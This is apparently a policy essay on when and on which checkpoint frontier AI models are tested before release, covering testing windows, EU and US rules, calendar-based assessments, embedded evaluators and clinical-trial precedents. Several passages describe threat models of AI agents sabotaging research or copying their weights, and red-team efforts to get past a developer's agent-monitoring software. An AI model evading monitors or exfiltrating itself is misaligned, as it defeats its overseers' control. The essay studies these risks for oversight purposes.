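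Testing several checkpoints can improve the estimate for the latest one and help predict the next. Suppose a developer tests five evenly spaced checkpoints, each on a fresh set of 100 tasks with a standard error of 5 points, and the true score rises in a straight line. Fitting a line through all five results reduces the standard error for the latest checkpoint to 3.9 points. The same line predicts the score of an untested sixth checkpoint with a standard error of 5.2 points, almost as precise as a direct test. This calculation assumes that the score keeps rising in a straight line. If the model learns to work as an agent only in the last stage of post-training, the forecast will be too low.

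Testing during training also catches dangers that exist before release. A checkpoint can do harm if it is stolen or if staff use it as an agent on internal systems, even if the company never sells it. OpenAI's early warning about Astra's hacking ability came from this kind of testing, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* confirmed at launch that the model had reached the Critical level. If a rule had required a test only on the finished model, the stricter security would have come later. But such a rule need not forbid earlier tests, so this is a reason to add tests during training and only a weak reason to oppose a required test at the end.

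More tests also give the developer more results to choose from. A developer with five scores could use them to draw a good trend line or could report only the lowest, and readers can tell which it did only if it publishes all five with their dates.

### What a reader can check

Current policies give readers little to check developers' choices of checkpoint and timing against. OpenAI writes that if a model might pose a severe risk before release, it "will select an appropriate checkpoint during development". Its *Frontier Governance Framework* says that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". Almost any choice of model version and test date would be consistent with both statements.

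Even a careful report can leave out what readers need to judge a choice of checkpoint. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says at the start of the section on catastrophic risk that it ran all the section's evaluations on the final snapshot. Two pages later, it says that several of the biology scores come from an earlier snapshot without refusal training, which it calls "representative". Avoiding refusals is a good reason to use that snapshot, but readers would need results from both snapshots on the same tasks to judge whether it was representative.

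Defenders of the present system can point to checks that don't depend on the public. Anthropic promises to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, lets staff report breaches anonymously, and commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. These should deter plain dishonesty. But the annual review covers whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, so a reviewer can't fault it for picking a convenient checkpoint if no procedure specifies which one to pick.

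Outside experts who read the full evidence could question that choice. Anthropic requires such a review when the public version of a report leaves out important information and the report covers a model that Anthropic itself has judged to be over the threshold for automated research. It also promises a review, public or private, whenever its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint company directors, asks for one. Karnofsky would have preferred the automatic requirement to start at a somewhat lower capability level, but he defends the caution. He argues that a reviewer with confidential access could damage the company unfairly and that the company would struggle to respond in public. He also says impartial reviewers are hard to find, because Anthropic's employees have friends throughout the AI safety community and may become major donors to its nonprofits. The company was nevertheless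 arranging a voluntary review of its first risk report when he wrote.

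## The case for a minimum testing period on the model to be released

An outside reviewer can question a developer's evidence, but the developer chose when the tests ran, how long they lasted and which model version they used. Some evaluators and researchers therefore want outsiders to be guaranteed time to test the version that will be released, for a period the developer can't shorten. The usual figure is 20 business days, or four weeks, which appears in a European code of practice and in a standard that evaluators wrote.

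In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with months for earlier ones. An unnamed person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both accounts may be right, since automated tests repeat known questions quickly but won't find an ability that nobody thought to test. The GPT-4 example is also a problem for supporters of a four-week minimum, because testers would not have found those capabilities in four weeks either.

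### What fills four weeks

METR needs at least one to two weeks for its time-horizon test, which it has run many times on existing tasks. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) concludes that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. They can try basic prompts and public benchmarks, but they usually lack the time to design new tests, build a harness for the model or repeat runs that failed. Evaluators' access to recent models before release has ranged from three working days to about four weeks, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that the blogger miclchen compiled with an AI model and spot-checked. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time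 to develop.

Testers spend the first days on setup. They check that the developer's connection returns complete answers and lets them run enough tasks. They then adapt the harness to the new model, which is open-ended work. Next come the scored runs. Long agent tasks can take hours each, and testers repeat them. Testers then read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did, because a refusal or a broken tool may have caused a failure, rather than a lack of ability. In biology and chemistry, specialists also have to judge whether the model's advice would work, and the disagreement among Anthropic's chemists shows that one opinion is not enough. Finally, the testers write up their findings and the developer checks the text for confidential information.

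Most of these steps take about as long in a short window as in a long one, so a short window mainly cuts into the harness work. Suppose everything except harness work takes eight days. On the invented elicitation curve used earlier, with a ceiling of 70% and a threshold of 60%, the length of the window then matters a great deal:

| Length of window (working days) | Days left for harness work | Score reached |
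|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 15% |
| 15 | 7 | 41% |
| 20 | 12 | 54% |
| 30 | 22 | 66% |

Doubling the window from ten days to 20 gives the testers six times as long to improve the harness. The model is still below the threshold when the 20-day test ends, and would cross it on day 24. Real evaluators lose less in a short window than these testers do, because they overlap the steps, start from an old harness and can finish writing after their access ends. The arithmetic supports a longer window, but not 20 days in particular.

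### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the European Commission released a Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to help companies comply. The Code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act whether or not they follow the Code. Those that follow it can use it to show that they meet their obligations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

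Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories give their evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt tests, debug and run them, and analyse the results. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of a period "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Appendix 3.5 extends the same standard to independent external evaluators. A signatory must bring in such evaluators unless the model is similar to one it has already found safe, or it searched early and found no one qualified.

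This is weaker than a guarantee of 20 days with the finished model. The drafters put the number in an example and gave no calculation for it, although Charnock and colleagues write at one point that the Code requires the 20 days. The period also covers the whole evaluation, including design work that a team could do before the release candidate exists, and the appendix does not tie the 20 days to one checkpoint.

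The Code's glossary generally defines "the model" as all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, versions of these with few or no safeguards, and widely used ones. A signatory therefore can't satisfy the Code by testing only a version that refuses dangerous requests. The elicitation rules also require testers to match the skill of people who might misuse the model and the tools its users are likely to have.

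Signatories to the Code run lighter tests, such as automated ones, during development, at trigger points they describe and justify in their safety frameworks. They complete a full assessment at least once before release, but they need not repeat earlier parts that are "still appropriate". OpenAI defended its o1 tests on the grounds that the later changes were only incremental, an argument that would easily satisfy this wording. The Code does require companies to put more of this reasoning in writing. They must include a safety margin that allows for later gains in capability and for poor elicitation, and give details of it in a report to the EU's AI Office.

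If a company deliberately changes a model already on sale in a way that seriously undermines the case that it is safe, for example through further post-training, the rules require a new full assessment before the company offers the changed version. The company must also update the report for each of its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip this update if the model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed, if a more capable model will go on sale within a month, or if the model counts as similar to a safe one.

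The AI Office receives the full report, including a description of the access and resources that external evaluators had, but the public gets only a summary, and only where the risk makes one necessary. The company may submit the full report up to 15 business days after launch if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and has an interim version giving the reasons for release.

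### The evaluators' standard and levels of access

AEF-1 is a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for independent testing. The forum's founding members include METR, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), and the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's main provisions. In a passage that miclchen quotes, the standard describes at least 20 business days as "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems". The forum's members would benefit from longer testing periods, but they also know how long testing takes.

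Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that AEF-1 also covers computing power, technical access and evaluators' freedom to choose their methods and present their results. Their study of 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises run by government AI safety institutes indirectly supports guaranteed access. Evaluators who designed tests but did not control resources such as computing power and access to models never achieved more than partial independence. An evaluator whose access depends on a developer's goodwill has a similar problem, though the cases studied are quite different from a contract between METR and OpenAI.

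Time is also worth more when evaluators can see more of the model. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, which they match to the standards of practice named in the Code:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: testers send prompts and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
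| AL2 | Grey-box: testers also see some internal signals and can train the model on their own data | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: testers can inspect and change the model's internal states | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Even black-box access (AL1) can include helpful-only models and checkpoints from several points in training, which could let an evaluator compare an early version with the final one. With grey-box access, evaluators can train the model on a dangerous subject to bring out abilities that prompting alone doesn't reveal. They can also read the probabilities the model assigns to its answers, which reduces the effect of chance on a score. These methods take time to set up, so evaluators can make little use of deep access if a company grants it for only three days.

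### American law on timing

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). It requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and report how far third-party evaluators took part. The law sets a deadline for the report but does not set a minimum testing period or specify which checkpoint the tests must cover.

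New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must register with the state by then and publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers must publish transparency reports on their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but none of these duties guarantees testers a minimum amount of time with a model before its release. The state opened the registration portal on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

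An Illinois law takes effect in 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three states' laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Such laws could still help outsiders by making a company publish its plans. If a developer promised 20 days of testing in its framework, an attorney general could compare its conduct with that promise.

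President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to give the federal government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. That is about 21 business days, close to the European Code's example, but the order's figure is a maximum, whereas the Code's is a minimum. Participation is voluntary, and the government cannot approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The order provides for access by government agencies, which is different from letting independent evaluators test a model and publish their findings.

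Officials completed the framework for these tests in August but had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 29 September, the White House unveiled another executive order and an accord with industry. At the unveiling, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

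### Delay and late changes to the model

At METR's estimated pace of one doubling every 131 days, time horizons grow by about 16% in four weeks. A company that waits that long while a rival doesn't could be that far behind at launch. It also has to assign staff to supervise the outside testers. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes its members as using third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves each company free to decide whether to delay a given launch.

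If the same minimum applied to every developer, much of the competitive disadvantage would disappear. It need not make releases less frequent, because a company can train its next model while outsiders test the current one. The extra wait may also be shorter than four weeks. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 more than six weeks after METR's observations on it, so a 20-day test could have fitted into that gap if Anthropic had settled on the release version early enough.

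The harder objection is that the release version often isn't settled. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a model may change so much during the 20 days that evaluators end up testing something too different from what the company releases. Freezing the model would prevent this, but the company would give up a month of improvements, including fixes to its safeguards.

Evaluators could avoid most of this loss by building their harness on a nearly finished checkpoint, then spending a few days running the scored tests on the release candidate. In the earlier example, 20 days of harness work on such a checkpoint produced a score of about 60%. If the harness works equally well on the released model, that model would score about 64%.

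A harness developed on an earlier version of the model may not work equally well on the final one, since models can respond differently to the same harness, as METR found when it changed its own. Evaluators would need time to notice such a problem and adjust, so the final version should have its own guaranteed testing period, even if it is much shorter than 20 days. A company that kept training after that would have to repeat the short test, which would give it a reason to finish its changes before handing over the model.

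### Small updates and leaks

A four-week test for every small update would be wasteful, and it could delay a repair that makes the model safer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) look for a balance between reviewing every minor change and checking too rarely. The Code exempts "similarly safe or safer" models from external evaluation. To qualify, a model must present no materially different danger from a reference model the company has already assessed. Its scores on quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error, although the company may disregard minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. It also must not differ in any known way that would make it materially more dangerous.

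The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published. This should stop a company from comparing each version only with the previous one, which could let many small gains add up to a large one without a full assessment.

Chance makes score comparisons less reliable, especially on small tests. Suppose a company gives each of two models its own set of 100 tasks, and the reference model's true score is 50%. For an equally capable new model to qualify for the lighter rule 95% of the time, the company would have to let it score up to about 12 points higher than the reference model. With that allowance, a model that had really gained ten points would qualify more than half the time. With 1,000 tasks per model, the allowance falls below four points, and the improved model would almost never qualify. A lighter rule for similar models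 can therefore work only if the quick tests are large enough to detect the improvements that matter.

Outside testing also creates security risks. Charnock and colleagues warn that grey-box access could reveal details of a model's design, that evaluators who work for several companies could carry knowledge from one to another, and that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to prepare a cyberattack. They propose safeguards used in other industries, including temporary accounts, records of who opened which files, confidentiality agreements and work on the developer's premises. Evaluators can also do much of their testing through a controlled connection, without holding the weights. These risks depend more on what evaluators can see and copy than on whether they have ten days or 20, so they are a better reason to limit the depth of access than its length.

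A minimum testing period before release can't protect anyone from a model the company's own staff already use, and a longer wait before launch may extend the time they use it without an outside test. Some critics would therefore separate testing from release altogether.

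## The case for testing on a regular calendar instead of at release

Some critics want outsiders to assess each company at regular intervals, whether or not it is about to launch anything. Its launch plans would then no longer determine when testing starts.

### Danger before the launch

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (METR, 17 January 2025, as dated in METR's *Updates*) compares release testing to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Such tests suit products that mainly endanger the people who buy them. A powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company, and a test shortly before launch comes too late for that kind of harm. Someone could steal the model's weights, or an employee could misuse it in secret. An AI agent working on the company's own systems could also pursue aims nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or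 copying its weights elsewhere, and could start doing so during training.

METR adds that training is harder to reverse than release. A company can withdraw a model from sale or stop its staff from using it, which ends the danger from that use. But the weights can still be stolen for as long as the company keeps them, even if it never trains the model further.

The essay calls for earlier tests, at a minimum before a model is widely used inside the company. It also calls for companies to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, guard the weights, monitor internal use, and protect whistleblowers. It does not propose a calendar, but a fixed date would be much easier to check than "before wide internal use", because a checkpoint may go from one team's experiment to everyday use without anyone recording when that happened.

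The argument for testing on a regular calendar is strongest for theft, sabotage by the model and automated AI research. It is weaker for misuse by customers, because a launch suddenly gives the model to many people, some of whom will want to do harm. METR accepts this, and wrote that release testing is probably necessary and that companies should continue it.

### Triggers based on computing power and time

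The first company safety policies already had triggers unconnected to release. These triggers relied on effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently the training uses it. In an example from Anthropic, a company that triples both its computing power and its efficiency raises its effective compute ninefold.

Anthropic's policy of September 2023 called for tests after each fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months, to catch gains from post-training. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

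If effective compute grew ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, an m-fold increase would take 12 × ln m / ln 9 months:

| Policy | Compute trigger | Months to reach it | Separate time trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | More than 2× | 3.8 | None |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4× | 7.6 | 3 months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6× | 9.8 | 3 months of fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4× | 7.6 | 6 months of post-training gains |

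At that pace, the time trigger would usually have come first at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But a compute trigger has the advantage of prompting tests sooner when progress speeds up. Anthropic defines a doubling of the rate of progress as effective compute growing 81-fold a year instead of ninefold. A fourfold increase would then take 3.8 months. With a test every six months, effective compute would grow ninefold between tests instead of threefold, so the calendar would allow the most growth between tests just when AI had begun to speed up AI research.

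Anthropic's first policy also had a safety buffer. Its tests were supposed to leave room for a sixfold increase in effective compute before a model became dangerous, so if staff retested after a fourfold increase, they would still have a factor of 1.5 left. This required a forecast that nobody knew how to make. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that in one domain its staff had not designed the tests to establish the buffer. They had used rough predictions instead, because their methods could not produce confident ones.

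The same review disclosed that Anthropic had completed its latest round of tests three days late. The company said staff used the extra days to improve elicitation and got better results. Some of the tests still lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests to six months because, it said, the three-month schedule had led teams to run frequent tests when they should have been improving them. It also dropped the sixfold buffer and a rule about spending 1% of compute on elicitation.

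Anthropic's experience supports arguments both for and against a regular testing calendar. A deadline can cut off elicitation just as a short access window does, and a team that must test every quarter has little time to build better tests. But the public learned about a three-day delay, and the poor elicitation behind it, because the company had promised a date and then checked whether it had met it.

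None of the compute triggers lasted. OpenAI's 2025 revision of its framework has no doubling rule. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind promises regular evaluations but doesn't specify a compute multiple or a number of months. Anthropic removed its fourfold trigger when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, and now sets an interval for publishing a report on the whole company.

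### Assessing several companies in the same months

In 2025, METR began planning to assess each AI company "as an entity", at regular intervals, for the risk that people lose control of its models (*Progress Report*, 2025). METR would then combine the results into a public judgement on the whole industry. The idea grew out of METR's pre-release work on GPT-5, when it tried to assess what near-future models might do as well as GPT-5 itself.

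The first exercise ran from February to March 2026 and led to the Frontier Risk Report, which METR published in May. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it privately how they used those models. METR asked what the AI agents inside these companies could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

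To answer the first question, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks and the companies' accounts of their agents' work. For the second, it collected incidents of bad behaviour, including some that companies reported privately. For the third, one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. METR then ran a similar test at OpenAI, where one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks. It published the results in October.

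What METR assessed did not depend on when the companies launched models or which ones they chose to release. METR assessed all four companies in the same two months, so no single company could easily arrange the date around its own next model, although each could refuse to take part. METR considers this approach "much more promising for assessing risks from misalignment" than assessing one model at launch, but it is judging its own method. The claim also covers only misalignment, and a report on whether agents could escape their overseers does not measure other risks, such as whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen.

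A second exercise followed from August to October 2026, six months after the first. METR also published a standing proposal that October, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which would have developers work with it to produce evidence on internal AI development and share it with the public. It has three parts:

- **Alignment.** METR would analyse a developer's internal incidents, and whether training might be hiding signs of worse behaviour.
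- **Control.** It would study whether the company's agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
- **AI research.** It would estimate how much automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company.

Most of this evidence comes from sources such as incident logs and records of internal use, rather than from test scores. These records build up over months, so evaluators lose less by reviewing them on an arbitrary date than by testing an arbitrary checkpoint. But the developer still holds the records, and METR can only study what it receives.

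### Anthropic's schedule for risk reports

Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models and actions as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. The report published on 14 August 2026 had a coverage date of 15 July, the full 30 days earlier.

A report must cover every model that is publicly available on the coverage date. It must also cover models that only Anthropic's staff use, if the company has determined by publication that they could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well above those of models in an earlier report. Any internal model that does large-scale research fully autonomously qualifies automatically. The August report included an unreleased model, which a schedule tied to releases would have left out.

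The rule for internal models does not mention chemical and biological weapons. A new ability to help make a pathogen would therefore not bring a model into the report before its release, although METR's point about theft applies equally to such a model.

Two events require an analysis outside the regular schedule:

- Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed.
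- Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose misalignment or automated-research risks significantly above those of every model it has analysed in public. It then has 30 days to publish.

In both cases, Anthropic decides what counts as significant. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes its finding, and staff may have been using the model for some time by then.

In each report, Anthropic must also explain how it decided to use any covered internal models that arrived since the previous report, and whether those decisions still look reasonable. It must describe important departures from the safeguards it had promised. There is no comparable requirement for a launch-day system card to revisit the last one, so regular reports give readers a review of past decisions that release documents don't have to include.

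GovAI welcomed the coverage of internal models and wrote in March 2026 that no other frontier company explained its decisions in such a structured way. It also objected that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework", because the company decides what to redact and must bring in outside reviewers only under narrow conditions. GovAI's comparison with existing law shows that calendar-based reporting exists outside Anthropic too. California's SB 53 already requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and the European Code has six-monthly updates.

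When the policy requires an outside review, Anthropic must send the report to the reviewers within a week of sending it to its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. The trust approves the reviewers. They see the text with almost no redactions and must say whether the public redactions are reasonable. By default, though, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve the report before the board and the trust receive it. Anthropic says it will work towards finishing outside reviews before that point.

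Reviews have so far taken longer than 30 days. On 8 May, METR (2026) published its assessment of the automated-research section of the first report, from February, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's two reviews of the August report came out on 20 October and 5 November, 97 and 113 days after the coverage date. In the second, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but thought the models might have crossed an early warning threshold. METR also studied a large amount of non-public data for that review, which takes time, and by November Anthropic had already released newer models. Such reviews can improve the next report, but they come too late to influence decisions about the models they cover.

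### Evaluators inside the company

A permanently present evaluator would not have to wait for a report. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. Gyges (2026), a critic of Amodei's essay, quotes it in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

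Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six people from METR nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team, along with company hardware and office space. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. METR wrote in its November review that Anthropic could redact non-public information, but that METR could disclose any redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material.

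Embedding evaluators in the company may help with the timing problem more than any other change. They could notice a new checkpoint when staff start using it and ask about it that week. They could also learn that the company had tested five versions and reported one, which an evaluator with ten days of access to a single version would struggle to find out.

Gyges, writing a month before the arrangement began, rejects the comparison with banking because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. Accountants would normally have to withdraw from auditing people they had lived with or dated. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff.

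METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic's policy also bars reviewers of its risk reports from having a financial interest in the company, or family, romantic or household ties to its staff. These rules address the most obvious conflicts of interest, but they don't answer the objection about authority, which seems to me stronger. An evaluator who fears losing access has a reason to soften a finding. Losing METR would embarrass Anthropic publicly, which gives the evaluators some leverage, but much less than a legal right to stay would.

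### Auditors under the White House accord

The agreement the White House unveiled on 29 September would bring auditors into more companies. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as signatories. The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and form a board committee to consider the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding" and its text leaves open the possibility of making the steps law later.

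The accord originally had no dates. In December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance by the latter date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

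Auditing a company's controls is also different from evaluating its models, so a company could pass the audit while testing its weakest checkpoint. The same is true of Anthropic's annual compliance review.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, doubts there is much to audit yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She also thinks it is hard to confidently bound the risk even a few months ahead. This complicates any regular reporting schedule, because a twice-yearly report has to stay roughly true for six months.

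### Models that arrive between reports

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after 15 July, so the August report did not have to cover it. Critics of a calendar can call this a flaw, because a company could publish a thorough report and then release a model that the report doesn't cover.

In this case the gap did little damage. Anthropic assessed Opus 5 in a system card at release, and the August report covered Mythos 5, the model it used for comparison. The gap could do more damage with a more capable model that stayed inside the company. If staff had started using one on 16 July, and Anthropic had judged that it did not require an early analysis, the next regular report might not have appeared until 14 February 2027, 213 days later. METR estimates that time horizons double every 131 days, and at that pace they would roughly triple during the wait. With a report every three months, the wait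 would be 121 days and time horizons would grow by a factor of 1.9.

Publishing more often would shorten the gap, but Anthropic has already found a three-month testing schedule too hurried. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) instead proposes a waiting period before a company uses a checkpoint for anything except safety testing. The company would send an auditor the checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights, and then wait a fixed number of days, initially ten and possibly rising to 90. The wait would apply to any model family with a checkpoint substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, and the auditor could allow an exception in an emergency.

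This proposal would close the gap that worries METR most, since no powerful model could go into ordinary internal use untested. The fingerprint would also prove later which version the company had submitted. The proposal would let the company keep training during the wait, because annawang fears that a ban on training would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints. But it would burden a company far more than a periodic report does. At the same doubling time, a ten-day wait would leave the company's researchers using models about 5% behind the newest ones in time horizon. With a 90-day wait, the newest models would have horizons 1.6 times as long as those in use. Someone would also have to decide when a new model is "substantially more capable", a judgement that a regular calendar avoids.

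### Who picks the date

A calendar reduces selective timing only if the company can't move the dates to suit itself. Anthropic can publish its next report at any time from 14 November 2026 to 14 February 2027, with a coverage date up to 30 days earlier, so it can choose any coverage date in a four-month range. Between mid-July and 9 November it released at least Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, so a range that long could easily let it place the coverage date just before or after an important model's release.

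Anthropic introduced the coverage date on 8 July, a week before the first one on 15 July. It explained that staff needed time to write a thorough report without adding the company's latest changes at short notice. That is a reasonable purpose, and nothing suggests that Anthropic chose 15 July to keep a model out of the report. Anthropic could get the same benefit with less discretion over timing if it announced each coverage date months ahead, or if an outside body set one date for all companies, much as METR examined four companies over the same period.

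Calendar testing doesn't have to cover every release, because release tests can continue alongside it. METR published its evaluation of Opus 5.5 on 22 September, in the middle of its second company-wide exercise, which shows that the two can run together. The periodic assessment would cover models the company hasn't released, while release tests would cover models that arrive after the assessment's coverage date.

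Doing both takes money and skilled people. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so money may be the smaller problem for now. The same few specialists would have to staff the company-wide assessments, the release tests and the embedded teams, and when a company releases a major model every few weeks, launches alone can take up all their time.

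## The case for fixing the plan in advance, as clinical trials must

Even when the date of a test is fixed, the people who run it can choose which results to count and when to stop collecting them. Drug companies once had much the same freedom in clinical trials, but journals and regulators restricted it, partly because a trial's published result could depend on which cutoff someone had chosen for the data. Some researchers now want AI developers to follow similar rules and write down their plan before anyone sees a score.

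### CLASS: the first six months of a longer trial

Ordinary painkillers such as ibuprofen can cause stomach ulcers, some of which bleed or perforate. Celecoxib, sold as Celebrex, is one of the COX-2 inhibitors, drugs designed to relieve arthritis with less of this harm. Its manufacturer tested it in the Celecoxib Long-term Arthritis Safety Study (CLASS), which ran from September 1998 to March 2000 and enrolled 8,059 patients. Half took celecoxib, and the rest took one of two older drugs, ibuprofen or diclofenac.

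Silverstein, Faich and colleagues (2000) published results from the first six months of treatment in *Gastrointestinal toxicity with Celecoxib vs nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*. Serious ulcer complications occurred at a yearly rate of 0.76% on celecoxib and 1.45% on the older drugs. That difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.09, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 9% of the time). When they added ulcers that caused symptoms without complications, the rates were 2.08% and 3.54%, a significant difference (P = 0.02). They concluded that celecoxib led to fewer ulcers and complications combined.

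Jüni, Rutjes and Dieppe (2002), in *Are selective COX 2 inhibitors superior to traditional non steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs?*, compared the article with the original plans and the fuller data held by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). CLASS was actually two trials, one against ibuprofen lasting up to 15 months and one against diclofenac lasting up to 12. The main outcome in both plans was complications alone. The later months mattered because the FDA had worried that COX-2 inhibitors might slow the healing of ulcers and so cause delayed complications. The plan allowed the company to claim a difference only if celecoxib beat the older drugs combined and then beat each one separately. Celecoxib failed the first comparison even in the six-month data (P = 0.09).

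The FDA's counts of ulcer complications in the main analysis show how much the six-month line changed:

| Period | Celecoxib (3,987 patients) | Ibuprofen or diclofenac (3,981 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| First six months | 11 | 20 |
| After six months | 6 | 1 |
| Whole trial | 17 | 21 |

Time on treatment after the sixth month was similar in the two groups, at about 880 and 820 patient-years, so it doesn't explain the split of six to one. With only seven events, though, chance would produce a split at least that bad for celecoxib about 7.5% of the time. The late events are too few to show that celecoxib becomes dangerous after six months, but including them removes most of the advantage the article reported.

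The authors later defended the six-month limit by arguing that vulnerable patients had dropped out of the comparison groups, which made the older drugs look safer towards the end. More patients did leave the ibuprofen group (65% by the end, against 55% on celecoxib). But Jüni and colleagues found that withdrawals had risen gradually, with no jump at six months, and saw no robust evidence that patients who left with stomach trouble were at higher risk of complications. The authors could have specified in advance how to handle dropouts. The full results already existed when they submitted their manuscript, but they did not tell the journal or its readers.

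Buyers ordered about 30,000 reprints of the article, and other papers had cited it 169 times by 2002. Most of the 58 doctors at a Swiss workshop in December 2001 did not know that anything was wrong with it.

### VIGOR: two closing dates in one trial

Merck sold its COX-2 inhibitor, rofecoxib, as Vioxx. In the VIGOR trial, Bombardier and colleagues compared it with naproxen in about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. They reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000 that rofecoxib roughly halved serious stomach events. They also reported more heart attacks among patients taking rofecoxib, but described the difference as naproxen lowering the risk.

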